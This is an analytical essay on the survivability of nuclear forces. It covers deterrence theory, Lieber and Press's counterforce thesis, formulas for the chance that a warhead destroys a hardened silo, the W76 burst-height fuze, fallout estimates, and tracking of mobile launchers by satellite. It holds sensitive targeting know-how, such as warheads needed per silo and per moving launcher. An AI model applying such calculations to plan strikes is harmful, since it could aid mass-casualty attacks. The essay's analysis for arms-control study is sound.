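# Precision, sensing and the erosion of survivable nuclear forces

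## What keeps a nuclear force able to strike back

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat is credible only if enough weapons, and the people and radios needed to order their use, would survive the worst attack the enemy could launch. Survivability is the likelihood that they would. Strategists call the nuclear attack that opens an exchange a first strike, and retaliation with the weapons that survive it a second strike.

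Counterforce attacks target the enemy's nuclear forces, including missiles, bombers, submarines, warhead stores and command posts. Countervalue attacks target cities, industry and people. Cities are much easier to destroy because they cannot move and one warhead wrecks a large part of a city. A disarming strike, meaning a first strike intended to leave the enemy unable to retaliate seriously, has to destroy almost all of the enemy's nuclear forces. The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued since 2006 that such strikes are becoming feasible, but in their 2020 book, *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, they judge that a victim with only a dozen working weapons left could still do terrible damage.

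Nuclear weapons that an enemy can destroy on the ground endanger both sides. Suppose two rivals each keep fifty missiles in the open at known sites, and each missile carries two warheads. Whichever side fires first can, in principle, use twenty-five missiles to destroy all fifty of its rival's and have twenty-five left. In a crisis, each government can see that the other would gain by firing first, and each knows that the other sees the same, so a false alarm may be enough to start a war that neither wants. If both forces could survive an attack, neither side would gain by firing first, and both could safely wait.

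### Hardening, concealment and numbers

RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, written as the 1960s approached, urged more spending on protecting launch vehicles "by mobility or hardening or concealment or dispersal" and on keeping information flowing to and from the centres of decision throughout a war. Lieber and Press reduce the methods to hardening, concealment and redundancy, which mostly means having many weapons.

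Hardening puts the weapon inside something difficult to destroy. The standard example is the silo, a reinforced underground shaft that holds one intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). The missile can survive a nearby nuclear explosion, but not one very close. However, the enemy knows where the silo is, because satellites detect its construction and it never moves.

Some ballistic missiles are protected by being hard to find. Mobile launchers, trucks that carry, raise and fire missiles, can leave their garrisons in a crisis and hide in forests, valleys or tunnels. Nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines, or SSBNs, hide at sea. Both are easy to destroy once located, so their safety depends almost entirely on staying hidden. Submarines lose that protection in port, and all six of China's SSBNs share one base on Hainan Island.

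Redundancy means owning more weapons than the attacker can deal with, and several kinds of them, so that one technical surprise does not expose the whole force. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* (2026) defends silos for this reason. It argues that without them, an enemy could destroy the bombers and submarines at their bases with relatively few warheads, whereas attacking hundreds of silos would use up a nearly prohibitive share of its best weapons. Heritage is a conservative American think tank advocating for silos, but its arithmetic is sound.

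Bombers on a runway are soft targets at known locations, and they survive only by scattering or taking off in time. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked five Russian air bases with non-nuclear drones. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) established from satellite images that the attack destroyed seven Tu-95 bombers, a type that carries nuclear cruise missiles. Russia has since moved most of its Tu-95s to a base in the far east of the country and scattered its other heavy bombers.

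Forces that survive an attack must still receive the order to fire. Kristensen and colleagues believe that the missiles of one Russian regiment, at Yurya, carry no nuclear warheads and instead serve as a backup system for transmitting launch codes.

This protection also keeps the other side's population hostage. Each government holds back because its rival could destroy its cities, and when both could do so even after absorbing a first strike, the condition is called mutual assured destruction. A 1974 article in the Congressional Record described a "mutual hostage relationship" between the superpowers that neither new weapons nor new plans could change. This balance depends on surviving weapons, because a state that could destroy its rival's arsenal first would free its own people from this threat while the rival's people remained exposed.

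Theorists disagree about how much of a nuclear force must survive an attack in order to deter one. Lieber and Press describe four schools. The first holds that the mere possibility of retaliation deters, so even a small and vulnerable arsenal is enough. The second holds that retaliation must be plausible. The third wants it to be nearly certain, though a few warheads on a few cities would be enough. The strictest wants it to be both certain and massive, because a leader in a desperate crisis may accept terrible risks. Better missile guidance therefore matters little to the first school but may matter a great deal to the last.

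### The case that survivability is eroding

In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, Lieber and Press (2016) accept that confidence in the survival of nuclear forces was once justified, because neither superpower could have disarmed the other after the mid-1960s. Each had an enormous arsenal spread over several kinds of launcher, and the guidance systems of the time were too inaccurate to destroy so many targets. Any large attempt would also have spread enough radioactive fallout to kill or injure millions of civilians.

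Lieber and Press argued in *The End of MAD?* (2006), whose title refers to mutual assured destruction, that the United States was "on the verge of attaining nuclear primacy", meaning it could conceivably destroy the long-range arsenals of Russia and China in a first strike. American weapons had steadily improved since the Cold War, while Russia's force had sharply eroded and China's had modernized very slowly. Lieber and Press supported the claim with a simple exchange model, which assigns attacking warheads to a list of targets and estimates how many targets survive. Russia was the hardest case because it had the next largest arsenal, but in the model even Russia could lose everything. A sceptical specialist remarked in the blog post *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006) that they literally meant every single Russian strategic launcher.

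*Beyond MAD* (Safranchuk, 2006) reports that Russian commentators rejected both the logic and the method of Lieber and Press's argument, then speculated about why it had been published. Lieber and Press had taken nuclear primacy to be an intentional American goal. By 2016 they thought the goal was wider, and called it strategic primacy, meaning the ability to defeat an enemy's nuclear forces by any means, nuclear or otherwise.

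Lieber and Press's 2017 article, "The New Era of Counterforce", moved their argument from one country's advantage to technology in general. Their summary of it in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* takes the three lines of protection in turn. Greater accuracy undermines hardening. By their figures, the chance that one American submarine-launched warhead destroys a hardened silo rose from about 9 percent in 1985 to about 90 percent. Better sensing makes concealment harder. The American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, but searchers now have better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and computers that pass the results on quickly. Arms cuts have also reduced the number of targets. Lieber and Press add that advances in missile defence, artificial intelligence, anti-submarine warfare and cyber operations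 make each of these trends worse for the defender.

The evidence is not equally strong for all three parts. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, finds the trends persuasive but notes that secrecy left Lieber and Press without current data on submarines, so they had to argue from American success in tracking Soviet boats during the Cold War. That record shows that submarines have been vulnerable, but not whether they are now. Ludvik also observes that Lieber and Press hardly examine the decline in arsenal size and mostly point to the well-known reductions after the Cold War.

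The article became the third chapter of the 2020 book, where it supports a broader argument about world politics. Many theorists had expected nuclear weapons to calm great-power rivalry, because a state that can always retaliate has little to fear. Lieber and Press argue that states kept competing for better weapons throughout the Cold War, and still do, because they know they can escape nuclear stalemate.

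They concede that a state can still deploy nuclear forces in a way that protects them, and that the most powerful countries should be able to do so. Weaker countries with small arsenals will struggle. In 2016 they had gone further, allowing that many countries, given time and motivation, could greatly increase the survivability of their forces. Their thesis is therefore that protecting a nuclear force has become harder and that some states cannot do it. Ludvik names North Korea as the prime example, but he sees reason for less alarm in the historical record. Small arsenals have always been of doubtful survivability, and stronger enemies have contemplated destroying them, yet no crisis between a small nuclear power and a great power able to disarm it has ended in a disarming strike. He credits conventional deterrence above all, along with alliances, norms and geography.

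### American, Russian and Chinese forces in 2026

Governments publish little about their arsenals. The usual public figures come from Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists, who work from satellite images, official statements and old treaty data. The table gives their January 2026 estimates from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), excluding retired warheads.

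| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Warheads on missiles or at operational bases | 1,770 | 1,796 | perhaps 34 |
| ICBM launchers | 400, in silos | 324, in silos and on trucks | 475: 343 silos, 132 trucks |
| Missile submarines (most missiles they can carry) | 14 (280) | 13 (208) | 6 (72) |
| Nuclear bombers | 65 | 60 | 20 |

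The three countries protect their forces differently. The United States has no mobile ICBMs and relies on submarines, which carry about 970 of its roughly 1,370 warheads on ballistic missiles. Russia uses every method in the table. China stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers, so it depends on hours or days of rising tension in which to load them. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, consider that warning likely. They also judge that even a large nuclear power could not prevent some retaliation, because China's launchers are in tunnels across vast mountain areas, but they give no calculation to support this.

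China's new silos could help protect its missiles through both numbers and concealment. China has built or is building 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles in three northern desert fields, with the silos about three kilometres apart. The Pentagon says that more than 100 hold missiles, but Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial satellite images and found no sign of loading on that scale. An attacker who could not tell full silos from empty ones would have to target all 343 Chinese silos. Using two warheads against each would take 686, half the number the United States now has on its ballistic missiles.

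The world's inventory of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,187 at the start of 2026, mostly in the 1990s, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). The total is still shrinking, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired weapons. Usable stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads during 2025, partly because analysts revised their count of Russian ones. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. China, which lagged behind in 2006, probably has the fastest-growing arsenal in the world.

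In *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) treat China as a third leading nuclear power. They want Washington to rethink its core nuclear missions, including its rule against deliberately targeting civilians, in the hope of avoiding a new arms competition. This position differs considerably from their earlier claim that the United States was on the verge of nuclear primacy. The arguments about accuracy and sensing do not depend on the number of warheads, but the conclusion that an entire large arsenal could be destroyed does.

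### The chain an attacker must complete

To disarm any of these forces, an attacker has to complete several tasks for every weapon. It must find the weapon, which takes a sensor with a view of the right stretch of road or ocean at the right moment. It must then identify it, since a missile truck under a net looks much like other heavy vehicles and the owner may have put out decoys. It has to keep tracking the target, because a warhead from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive and a truck can be many kilometres away by then. The warhead must land close enough to destroy the target. The attacker then has to confirm the result and fire again if the strike failed. Last, it must deal with any weapons that survive.

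If each of the first five steps works 95 percent of the time against a given launcher, and failures are independent, all five work about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵), and about 23 of a hundred launchers survive. If each step works 99 percent of the time, about five survive. With three warheads apiece, as many as China's largest mobile missile can carry, those five would have 15 warheads, more than the dozen that Lieber and Press think could do terrible damage. Real failures are seldom independent, because bad weather or a clever decoy can disrupt the search for many launchers at once, and a single intelligence success can expose many.

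The hardest part of an attack depends on how the weapons are based. Against a silo, the attacker completes the first three steps years in advance, so the main difficulty is hitting it. Against a truck or a submarine, the earlier steps are harder than the hit. The attacker needs other tools to deal with weapons that survive, such as missile defences that shoot down warheads in flight or cyber attacks that stop a launch order from arriving. Lieber and Press count these tools among the means of achieving strategic primacy. The present American missile defence system is not intended to stop an attack by China.

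## Accurate warheads against hardened silos

An attacker's main difficulty in destroying a silo is hitting it. Lieber and Press argue that this has become much easier, and their argument relies on a short formula for the chance that one warhead destroys one silo. The formula is easier to judge with some understanding of what a nuclear explosion does to a silo.

### How an explosion destroys a silo

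*Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos* (Snyder, 2024) uses test data and official studies from the Cold War to analyse how a warhead damages a silo and its missile. When a warhead explodes at or near the ground, a wave of compressed air spreads outwards and strikes the soil, jolting both the soil and the silo. The missile inside is mounted on springs, foam or dampers, so it lags behind the moving shaft until the wall crosses the gap between them, called the rattlespace, and strikes it. The collision can wreck the missile even though the concrete and the steel door may remain intact.

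When a one-megaton warhead, equal to a million tons of TNT, explodes on hard rock, the crater and the strong shock around it fade almost to nothing about 300 metres out. Snyder calculates that the jolt from the passing air blast does damage farther out, ruining a missile in an American silo up to 369 metres away.

Analysts rate a silo's hardness by the peak overpressure it can withstand, which is the highest pressure above that of ordinary air, in pounds per square inch (psi). Snyder puts American silos at 2,000 psi, Russian ones at 900 to 1,500, and Chinese ones at probably no more than 1,500, though he considers any Chinese estimate highly uncertain. American engineers spent years trying to get past 2,000 psi, but better springs take up some of the rattlespace, the gap between the missile and the silo wall. The protective canister for the MX, a large American missile of the 1980s, narrowed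 this gap, and improved springs only made up the loss.

Overpressure is a convenient proxy for the jolt that damages a silo. A silo that survives 1,000 psi from a 500-kiloton warhead may fail at the same pressure from a one-megaton warhead, because the larger explosion's pressure lasts longer. Hardness ratings are usually given for a one-megaton explosion, so applying them to smaller warheads makes an attack look somewhat more effective than it would be.

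### Why miss distance matters more than yield

The lethal radius is the distance within which a given warhead destroys a given silo. The circular error probable, or CEP, is the radius of the circle around the aim point in which half the warheads land. If the misses scatter around the silo in a bell curve, equally in every direction, then one warhead destroys the silo with probability

P = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

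When the lethal radius equals the CEP, P is 50 percent, as the definition of CEP requires. If the lethal radius is 200 metres and the CEP is 400 metres, their ratio is one half and its square is one quarter. The silo survives with probability 0.5^0.25, or 84 percent, so the warhead has a 16 percent chance of destroying it. If the CEP falls to 100 metres, the ratio becomes two and its square four. The silo then survives with probability 0.5^4, about 6 percent, and the same warhead's chance of destroying it rises to 94 percent.

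A more powerful warhead also improves the odds, but slowly. A blast's energy spreads through a volume, so the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield. *Counterforce Revisited* (Glaser and Fetter, 2005) gives an example in which one ton of explosive produces about 100 psi at 10 metres and a thousand tons produce the same pressure at 100 metres. Multiplying the yield by eight therefore helps only as much as halving the CEP. Raising the odds from 16 to 94 percent without improving accuracy would take a warhead 64 times as powerful.

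### From 9 percent to 90 percent

The Belfer Center brief reports that a submarine-launched warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo rose from 9 percent in 1985 to 90 percent in 2017. By the formula, the ratio of lethal radius to CEP therefore grew roughly fivefold, from 0.37 to 1.82.

Accuracy may not account for all of it. American submarines carry two main types of warhead, the 100-kiloton W76 and the 455-kiloton W88. If the 1985 figure is for the W76 and the later one is for the W88, the larger explosion accounts for a factor of about 1.7, and the CEP had to shrink only to about a third of its old value.

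Lieber and Press, in *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability* (2018), give the best submarine warhead a lower chance of destroying a hardened silo, roughly 80 percent, which implies a fourfold rise. The lower figure may allow for missile failures, since a missile that works 90 percent of the time, carrying a warhead with a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, succeeds 81 percent of the time. The best land-based warhead improved much less, from a 54 percent chance in 1985 to about 75 percent now. The larger change is that submarine missiles, once suited mainly to attacking cities and unprotected bases, now threaten silos as well.

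A ballistic missile steers only in the early part of its flight, after which its warheads coast. A small error in position or speed at that point becomes a large miss thousands of kilometres away. Submarine-launched missiles used to have the largest errors because crews did not know exactly where they were when they fired. GPS and other positioning systems removed most of that error. Better inertial sensors, which track a missile's movement by measuring its acceleration, and star sightings in flight reduced the rest. Submarines can also fire from close range and unexpected directions, which gives the target country less warning.

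### The burst-height fuze

A new fuze made the smaller American warhead, the W76, more effective against hardened silos without changing the missile's accuracy. Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol (2017) examined this fuze, which the US Navy has fitted since 2009, in *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability*. A fuze sets off a warhead, and the old one did so at a fixed height.

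An explosion can destroy a silo from above as well as from beside it. The points at which a 100-kiloton burst would put enough pressure on the silo to destroy it form a dome over it, which Kristensen and colleagues call the lethal volume. Because warheads come in at a slant, one that is going to land slightly too far away often passes through the dome first, but with the old fuze it exploded only after leaving it.

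The new fuze measures the warhead's altitude by radar while it is still 60 to 80 kilometres up, before the atmosphere has slowed it much. A warhead that is higher than planned will land long, and one that is lower will land short. The fuze then sets the burst height so that the warhead explodes inside the dome. A warhead that falls short may hit the ground before it reaches the dome, so planners aim about one CEP beyond the silo to make most warheads pass over it.

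Kristensen and colleagues assumed a CEP of about 100 metres for the Trident II, the missile that carries these warheads. The lethal distance against a silo hardened to 10,000 psi is also about 100 metres, so a warhead with the old fuze had about an even chance of destroying it. The new fuze raises the chance to 86 percent, nearly that of three warheads with the old fuze. Against a 2,000 psi target, the chance rises from 83 to 99 percent. In the formula, the rise to 86 percent is equivalent to shrinking the CEP from 100 metres to about 60.

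The effect on the whole force was large because the W76 is the most numerous American warhead. About a fifth of the warheads on American submarines could destroy hardened silos in 2007, and all of them could by 2017. Kristensen and colleagues calculated that using two W76s against each of Russia's 136 silos would take 272 warheads and leave 79 percent of the warheads on American ballistic missiles for other targets.

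Defense Department budget documents for 2016, quoted in Physics Today's *Did a warhead’s refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?*, describe the refurbished W76's fuze as adding "an efficient hard target kill capability", although the government had told the public that the refurbishment was for safety and reliability. In 1997 Rear Admiral George Nanos, who ran the Navy's missile programme, had already written that a new fuze would let the small warhead meet the Trident II's original requirement against hard targets.

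### What the formula leaves out

Lieber and Press test these gains on a hypothetical force of 200 silos, with two warheads aimed at each. In 1985, 42 silos would have survived, because a silo had a 46 percent chance of surviving one shot with the best land-based warhead of the time and a 21 percent chance (0.46²) of surviving two. They write that a comparable strike in 2018 could destroy every silo.

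By the same arithmetic, two independent shots, each with an 80 percent chance of destroying a silo, leave it standing 4 percent of the time, or about 8 silos out of 200. The chance that none survives is about one in 3,500. If each surviving missile carried two warheads, the victim could retaliate with 16, which is above Lieber and Press's threshold of a dozen. A third warhead per silo reduces the expected number of survivors to between one and two, and a fourth reduces it to well below one, but four per silo requires 800 warheads. Destroying every silo with two warheads each therefore depends on improvements that the basic formula does not include, and several of the factors it omits favour the defender.

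Such calculations have misled people before. In 1976 Paul Nitze, a veteran American official and arms negotiator, used the same formulas to warn that a Soviet first strike could destroy America's land-based missiles. Snyder notes that analysts quickly found important omissions in Nitze's calculation, and that the American debate had exaggerated what Soviet missiles could do. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, surveyed more than forty published models of nuclear exchanges. He concluded that most models of a Soviet strike on American silos gave "very exaggerated estimates of US losses" because they ignored major uncertainties, and that the results of an American strike were equally unclear. He also lists obstacles that still apply, including unreliable missiles, biased aim, uncertain silo hardness and warheads that interfere with one another.

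**Reliability.** The formula assumes that every warhead arrives and explodes. If one missile in ten fails, the fuzed W76's chance of destroying one of the hardest silos drops from 86 to 77 percent. A strike with two warheads on each of Russia's 136 silos would then leave about seven intact, compared with about three if every missile works. The figure of seven assumes that the two warheads aimed at each silo come from different missiles. If they come from the same missile, a single failure leaves the silo untouched, and about 16 survive.

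Lieber and Press now consider reliability the main hurdle, and their remedy is rapid retargeting. When a missile fails, commanders assign its targets to a reserve missile. American land-based launch centres gained the ability to do this within minutes in the 1990s, and submarines gained it in the early 2000s. Lieber and Press do not know whether American war plans make full use of it. Retargeting suits failures that are detected early, such as a booster breaking up after launch. If a warhead reaches its target but fails to explode, the attacker will not know until somebody inspects the silo. Replacements also arrive after the first wave, by which time the defender may have fired its remaining missiles.

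**Bias.** The formula assumes that the scatter of warheads is centred on the silo. In practice, every missile on a given route may err in the same direction, for example because gravity along a wartime path that nobody has flown in a test differs slightly from the values in the guidance computer. In the earlier example, with a lethal radius of 200 metres and a CEP of 100 metres, moving the centre of the scatter 100 metres to one side lowers each warhead's chance of destroying its silo from 94 to 81 percent. A strike on 200 silos with two warheads per silo then leaves between seven and eight intact on average, compared with fewer than one without the bias. The new fuze can compensate for errors along the flight path, including systematic ones, but not for errors to the left or right of the silo.

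Published figures for the hardness of Russian silos differ more than sixfold. Snyder relies on archival research that found a maximum of 1,500 psi in 1985. Kristensen and colleagues report that the American military assumes 10,000 psi or more for some types of silo. The table applies the formula, with Snyder's equation for the lethal radius, to a 100-kiloton warhead exploding on the ground without the new fuze.

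| Silo hardness | Lethal radius | Chance at CEP 400 m | Chance at CEP 200 m | Chance at CEP 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 psi | 189 m | 14% | 46% | 92% |
| 2,000 psi | 171 m | 12% | 40% | 87% |
| 10,000 psi | 99 m | 4% | 16% | 49% |

At a CEP of 100 metres, misjudging a silo's hardness can mean the difference between a near-certain kill and a roughly even chance. The new fuze narrows the gap considerably, with a kill probability of 99 percent against silos hardened to 2,000 psi and 86 percent against those hardened to 10,000 psi.

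The edge of the lethal radius is also less sharp than the formula implies, because soil and groundwater vary from silo to silo and warheads do not all explode with exactly the predicted force. Analysts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency therefore used a gradual curve, which gives a silo some chance of surviving a close hit and some chance of failing after a more distant one. Scholars who compared the two methods found either little difference or slightly more surviving silos with the agency's curve, so the formula's sharp cutoff causes only a small error.

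Hardening silos used to be a good defence against better missiles. In Leitenberg's example, a moderately accurate warhead that seriously threatens a 300 psi silo probably would not seriously threaten one hardened to 2,000 psi. By Snyder's equation, that hardening cuts the lethal radius of a one-megaton warhead from about 720 metres to 369. American silos have stayed at 2,000 psi while missiles have kept improving.

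Strategists use the word "fratricide" for the damage that one attacking warhead does to the next. An explosion can destroy or deflect a warhead that follows too closely, so planners have to leave at least three to five seconds between them. An explosion low enough to destroy a silo also vaporizes soil, which condenses after six to eight seconds into a cloud of dust over the target. Even small particles can wreck a warhead that hits them at reentry speed, and the cloud takes about twenty minutes to settle. An attacker could therefore use about two warheads against each silo before the cloud formed, and a third or fourth added little.

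Lieber and Press think accuracy has solved this problem. Dust from the first warhead protects a silo only if that warhead explodes and misses, since a warhead that breaks down on the way makes no dust and one that destroys the silo leaves nothing to protect. They write that such misses have virtually disappeared. That is true for silos hardened to 2,000 psi, which the fuzed W76 misses about once in a hundred shots. Against silos hardened to 10,000 psi it misses about 14 times in a hundred, so dust would still shield some of the hardest and most valuable silos.

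Lieber and Press call their 200-silo result the output of a targeting model. A real attack would also depend on the attacker's skill, the quality of its intelligence and whether the victim launched its missiles before the warheads landed. They say they are more confident in the trend than in any particular total, which is reasonable. Leitenberg also pointed to uncertainty about how missiles would perform in a massive simultaneous launch, which no country has ever carried out.

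### Smaller explosions and fewer deaths

For decades, the expected death toll was an obstacle to attacking silos. When an explosion's fireball touches the ground, it draws up soil and turns it into radioactive fallout, which the wind can carry hundreds of kilometres. The Arms Control Association's *Should Nuclear Weapons Be Made Less Lethal?* estimates that the blast from a 200-kiloton warhead would devastate about 30 square miles, and that fire could burn twice that area. Fallout from a burst on the ground could kill unsheltered people over an area two to three times larger still.

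Lieber and Press argued in 2016 that accurate delivery permits nuclear strikes with virtually no fallout, and therefore far fewer deaths. Their 2020 book explains why. Above a certain height, which depends on the yield, an explosion draws up very little soil. A high-yield warhead must explode below that height to destroy a silo, so it produces fallout. A low-yield warhead can destroy a silo from above that height, but only if it arrives almost exactly on target, which planners could not count on in the past.

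A one-kiloton warhead has a lethal radius of about 37 metres against a 2,000 psi silo. By the formula, a CEP of 100 metres and a fixed-height fuze give it a 9 percent chance of destroying the silo, as low as that of the submarine warhead of 1985. A 90 percent chance requires a CEP of about 20 metres. Guided bombs and cruise missiles can achieve that, but by Kristensen and colleagues' figure the Trident II is far less accurate. The strike on 200 silos and the strike with few deaths are therefore different attacks. Ballistic missiles can deliver hundreds of warheads quickly, but with yields that cause fallout. The weapons accurate enough to destroy silos without fallout mostly travel on aircraft or fly as slowly as aircraft.

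Snyder extends the argument to conventional weapons. He studied burrowing versions of two American cruise missiles, the sea-launched Tomahawk and the air-launched JASSM, which explode after entering the soil. An underground explosion shakes the ground directly instead of through the air. The force needed to wreck a missile in its silo is not public, so Snyder worked out how violently the ground moves at the edge of a nuclear warhead's lethal radius. He then asked how close a conventional explosion has to be to move the ground as much.

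These cruise missiles have a CEP of less than three metres, so a lethal radius of five or six metres is enough for a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo. Snyder found kill probabilities typically well above 90 percent, comparable to those of American nuclear ballistic missiles. He is more doubtful about attacks through the silo's lid, because the owner could counter them with extra shielding, soil or a cage of wires.

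If he is right, Russia has grounds for its long-standing demand that arms treaties count such weapons. Their subsonic speed is a drawback in a disarming strike. The missiles might take an hour or more to reach a silo deep inside Russia or China, and hundreds of them would have to cross defended airspace without prompting the other side to fire.

Estimates of deaths from a nuclear attack remain very high. The physicist Frank von Hippel (2017), in *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"*, wrote that an American first strike on Russian or Chinese forces would inevitably kill millions. War on the Rocks' *Two Myths about Counterforce* (2023) cites a study of strikes on China's three desert silo fields, which estimated that millions would die if the population took shelter in time and tens of millions if it did not. Most of the dead would be in Beijing, which is 700 kilometres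 from the nearest field but usually downwind of all three. Thousands or tens of thousands more would die in North Korea, South Korea, Japan and Mongolia. Lieber and Press claim only that low-yield weapons can destroy their targets "in some cases", but those cases do not include attacking hundreds of silos with the present American missile force.

### How much vulnerable silos matter

The best-known published challenge to Lieber and Press's 2017 article concerns submarines. In their letter *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas argue that the article gives no technically valid basis for thinking America's missile submarines vulnerable, and that this omission casts doubt on the whole idea of a new era of counterforce. *International Security* printed the letter with a response from Lieber and Press. Snyder's later work on cruise missiles makes silos look more vulnerable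 than Lieber and Press had suggested, so the disagreement is mainly over what silo vulnerability implies.

Lieber and Press had already answered the submarine objection in a 2018 exchange with the physicist Alvin Saperstein, who wrote that, given the known laws of physics, the new technology could not prevent devastating retaliation from submarines hidden in the oceans. They again cited the tracking of Soviet submarines, and added that new American ones will have to evade sensors developed over the next thirty or forty years. Neither point concerns warhead accuracy, so even destroying every silo would not settle the argument.

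American policymakers reached a similar conclusion in 1983. After more than a decade of alarm over a "window of vulnerability", the Reagan administration and the Scowcroft commission it had appointed to study the problem accepted that silos were vulnerable. By Leitenberg's account, the commission held that the vulnerability of one part of the force did not really matter as long as the others remained safe.

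In the 2018 exchange, Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald, both then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also found the claim about accuracy credible but strategically limited, because only the United States and Russia kept a large share of their weapons in silos and both had known of the danger for decades. Lieber and Press replied that other nuclear states also depend on hardened structures that would be prime targets in a disarming strike, such as shelters for aircraft and mobile launchers, warhead bunkers and command posts. They also cited a 1976 article by John Steinbruner and Thomas Garwin, which had calmed fears of a disarming strike by listing the technical breakthroughs such a strike would need. Lieber and Press wrote that all of those breakthroughs had since happened.

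China's new silos have since made Carr and MacDonald's premise out of date. If these silos are no harder than Snyder thinks, a fuzed W76 that works would have about a 99 percent chance of destroying one, based on Kristensen and colleagues' figures. Firing two warheads, each from a different missile, at each of China's 343 silos would leave about four intact if one missile in ten failed. The attack would not hit China's mobile launchers or any submarine at sea.

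## Finding mobile launchers on land

A mobile missile launcher's main protection is concealment. A 100-kiloton warhead destroys a typical mobile launcher within about 2.9 kilometres, according to a study of American war planning cited in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li 2007). To destroy a silo hardened to 2,000 psi, the same warhead has to explode within about 170 metres. Missile accuracy therefore hardly matters against mobile launchers, but the attacker has to know where the launcher will be when the warhead arrives.

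The classic failure to find mobile launchers was in the Gulf War. In January 1991 Iraq began firing Scud missiles at Tel Aviv from trucks in its western desert, hoping to draw Israel into the war and split the coalition. The coalition controlled the air, and each launch revealed the launcher's position. It diverted hundreds of sorties to hunting the trucks, but Breaking Defense, a defence news site, calls this a "largely fruitless effort". The US Air Force's survey after the war could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed even one mobile launcher, and judged that most of the reported kills were decoys or other vehicles.

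Russia and China keep most of their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, where a surprise attack could hit them. Once they disperse the launchers by road in a crisis, an attacker has to find them.

### How quickly a sighting goes stale

Suppose a satellite spots a launcher moving at 50 kilometres an hour, and a warhead arrives ten minutes later. The launcher could have gone up to 8.3 kilometres in any direction, so it is somewhere in a circle of about 220 square kilometres. A warhead that destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres covers 28 square kilometres. About eight warheads would cover an equal area, but their circles must overlap to avoid gaps, which raises the number needed to about twelve. If the warhead arrives after three minutes, the launcher has gone at most 2.5 kilometres and one warhead is enough.

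| Delay | Farthest the launcher can go | Area it could be in | Warheads to cover the area | Warheads to cover only the roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 2.5 km | 20 km² | 1 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 8.3 km | 220 km² | 12 | 6 |
| 14 minutes | 11.7 km | 430 km² | 24 | 12 |
| 30 minutes | 25 km | 1,960 km² | 109 | 56 |

The last column uses Li's figure for the average density of Chinese roads, 170 metres per square kilometre. China has built many more roads since he wrote, so the true number is now closer to the one in the column before it. The area a launcher could have reached grows with the square of the delay, so an attack with missiles fired from another continent, which take half an hour to arrive, needs about nine times as many warheads as one with missiles that arrive in ten minutes.

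Li considered an attack by American submarines firing from 4,000 kilometres away, with a flight time of 14 minutes. The attacker would need two to four warheads for each launcher moving at 20 kilometres an hour, the legal limit on China's poorest standard roads in hilly country. It would need eight to sixteen at 40 kilometres an hour and forty to eighty at 90, a speed Li thinks would be technically challenging for such a heavy vehicle. He assumed that China would have about twenty such launchers. If the United States knew where all twenty were, several hundred warheads would probably destroy them, so movement alone could not protect them.

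China now has 132 mobile ICBM launchers. If the launchers move at 40 kilometres an hour, destroying them all would take between about 1,060 and 2,110 warheads by Li's method, more than the roughly 970 that American submarines carry. At 20 kilometres an hour it would take between 260 and 530, which the United States could supply. The growth of China's force has therefore made movement a real protection, but only for launchers that keep moving at a fair speed. One warhead is enough to destroy a launcher parked at a known spot.

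An attacker can also shorten the delay by firing from closer range or using a weapon that accepts new coordinates in flight. Ballistic warheads coast, so they cannot follow a truck. Cruise missiles can, but they are slow, and the sensors would have to track the launcher throughout the flight. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, attribute much of the present safety of mobile missiles and submarines to the difficulty of tracking them until a weapon lands.

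### Watching from orbit

Satellites can observe places deep inside another country in peacetime without violating its airspace, but those in low orbit cannot stay above one spot. In Li's example, a satellite 1,000 kilometres up circles the Earth every 105 minutes and has any one place in view for at most 13 minutes. A launcher can move unobserved during the revisit time, the wait until the next look.

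Commercial operators have greatly shortened the wait between satellite photographs of the same place. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, compare two generations of imaging satellites. The French SPOT satellites launched from 1986 weighed 1,800 kilograms, cost $200 million to build and could make out objects about 10 metres across. The SkySats of the American company Planet weigh 110 kilograms, cost less than $5 million and can make out objects half a metre across. Planet's 21 SkySats can photograph a chosen place six times a day on average, and the company plans to raise that to thirty.

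Even thirty photographs a day, taken at equal intervals, would be 48 minutes apart, long enough for a launcher to drive 40 kilometres. Images at that rate are good for studying garrisons and noticing that launchers have left, but not for following a launcher along a road. Cameras also need daylight and clear skies.

Radar satellites work at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines the echoes a satellite collects along its path into a detailed image, and it works best on stationary objects. To track moving vehicles, the operator switches the radar to a mode that detects the small frequency shift a vehicle's motion causes in its echo. This mode doesn't show parked vehicles, so an attacker needs both modes to follow a launcher that drives, stops and drives again.

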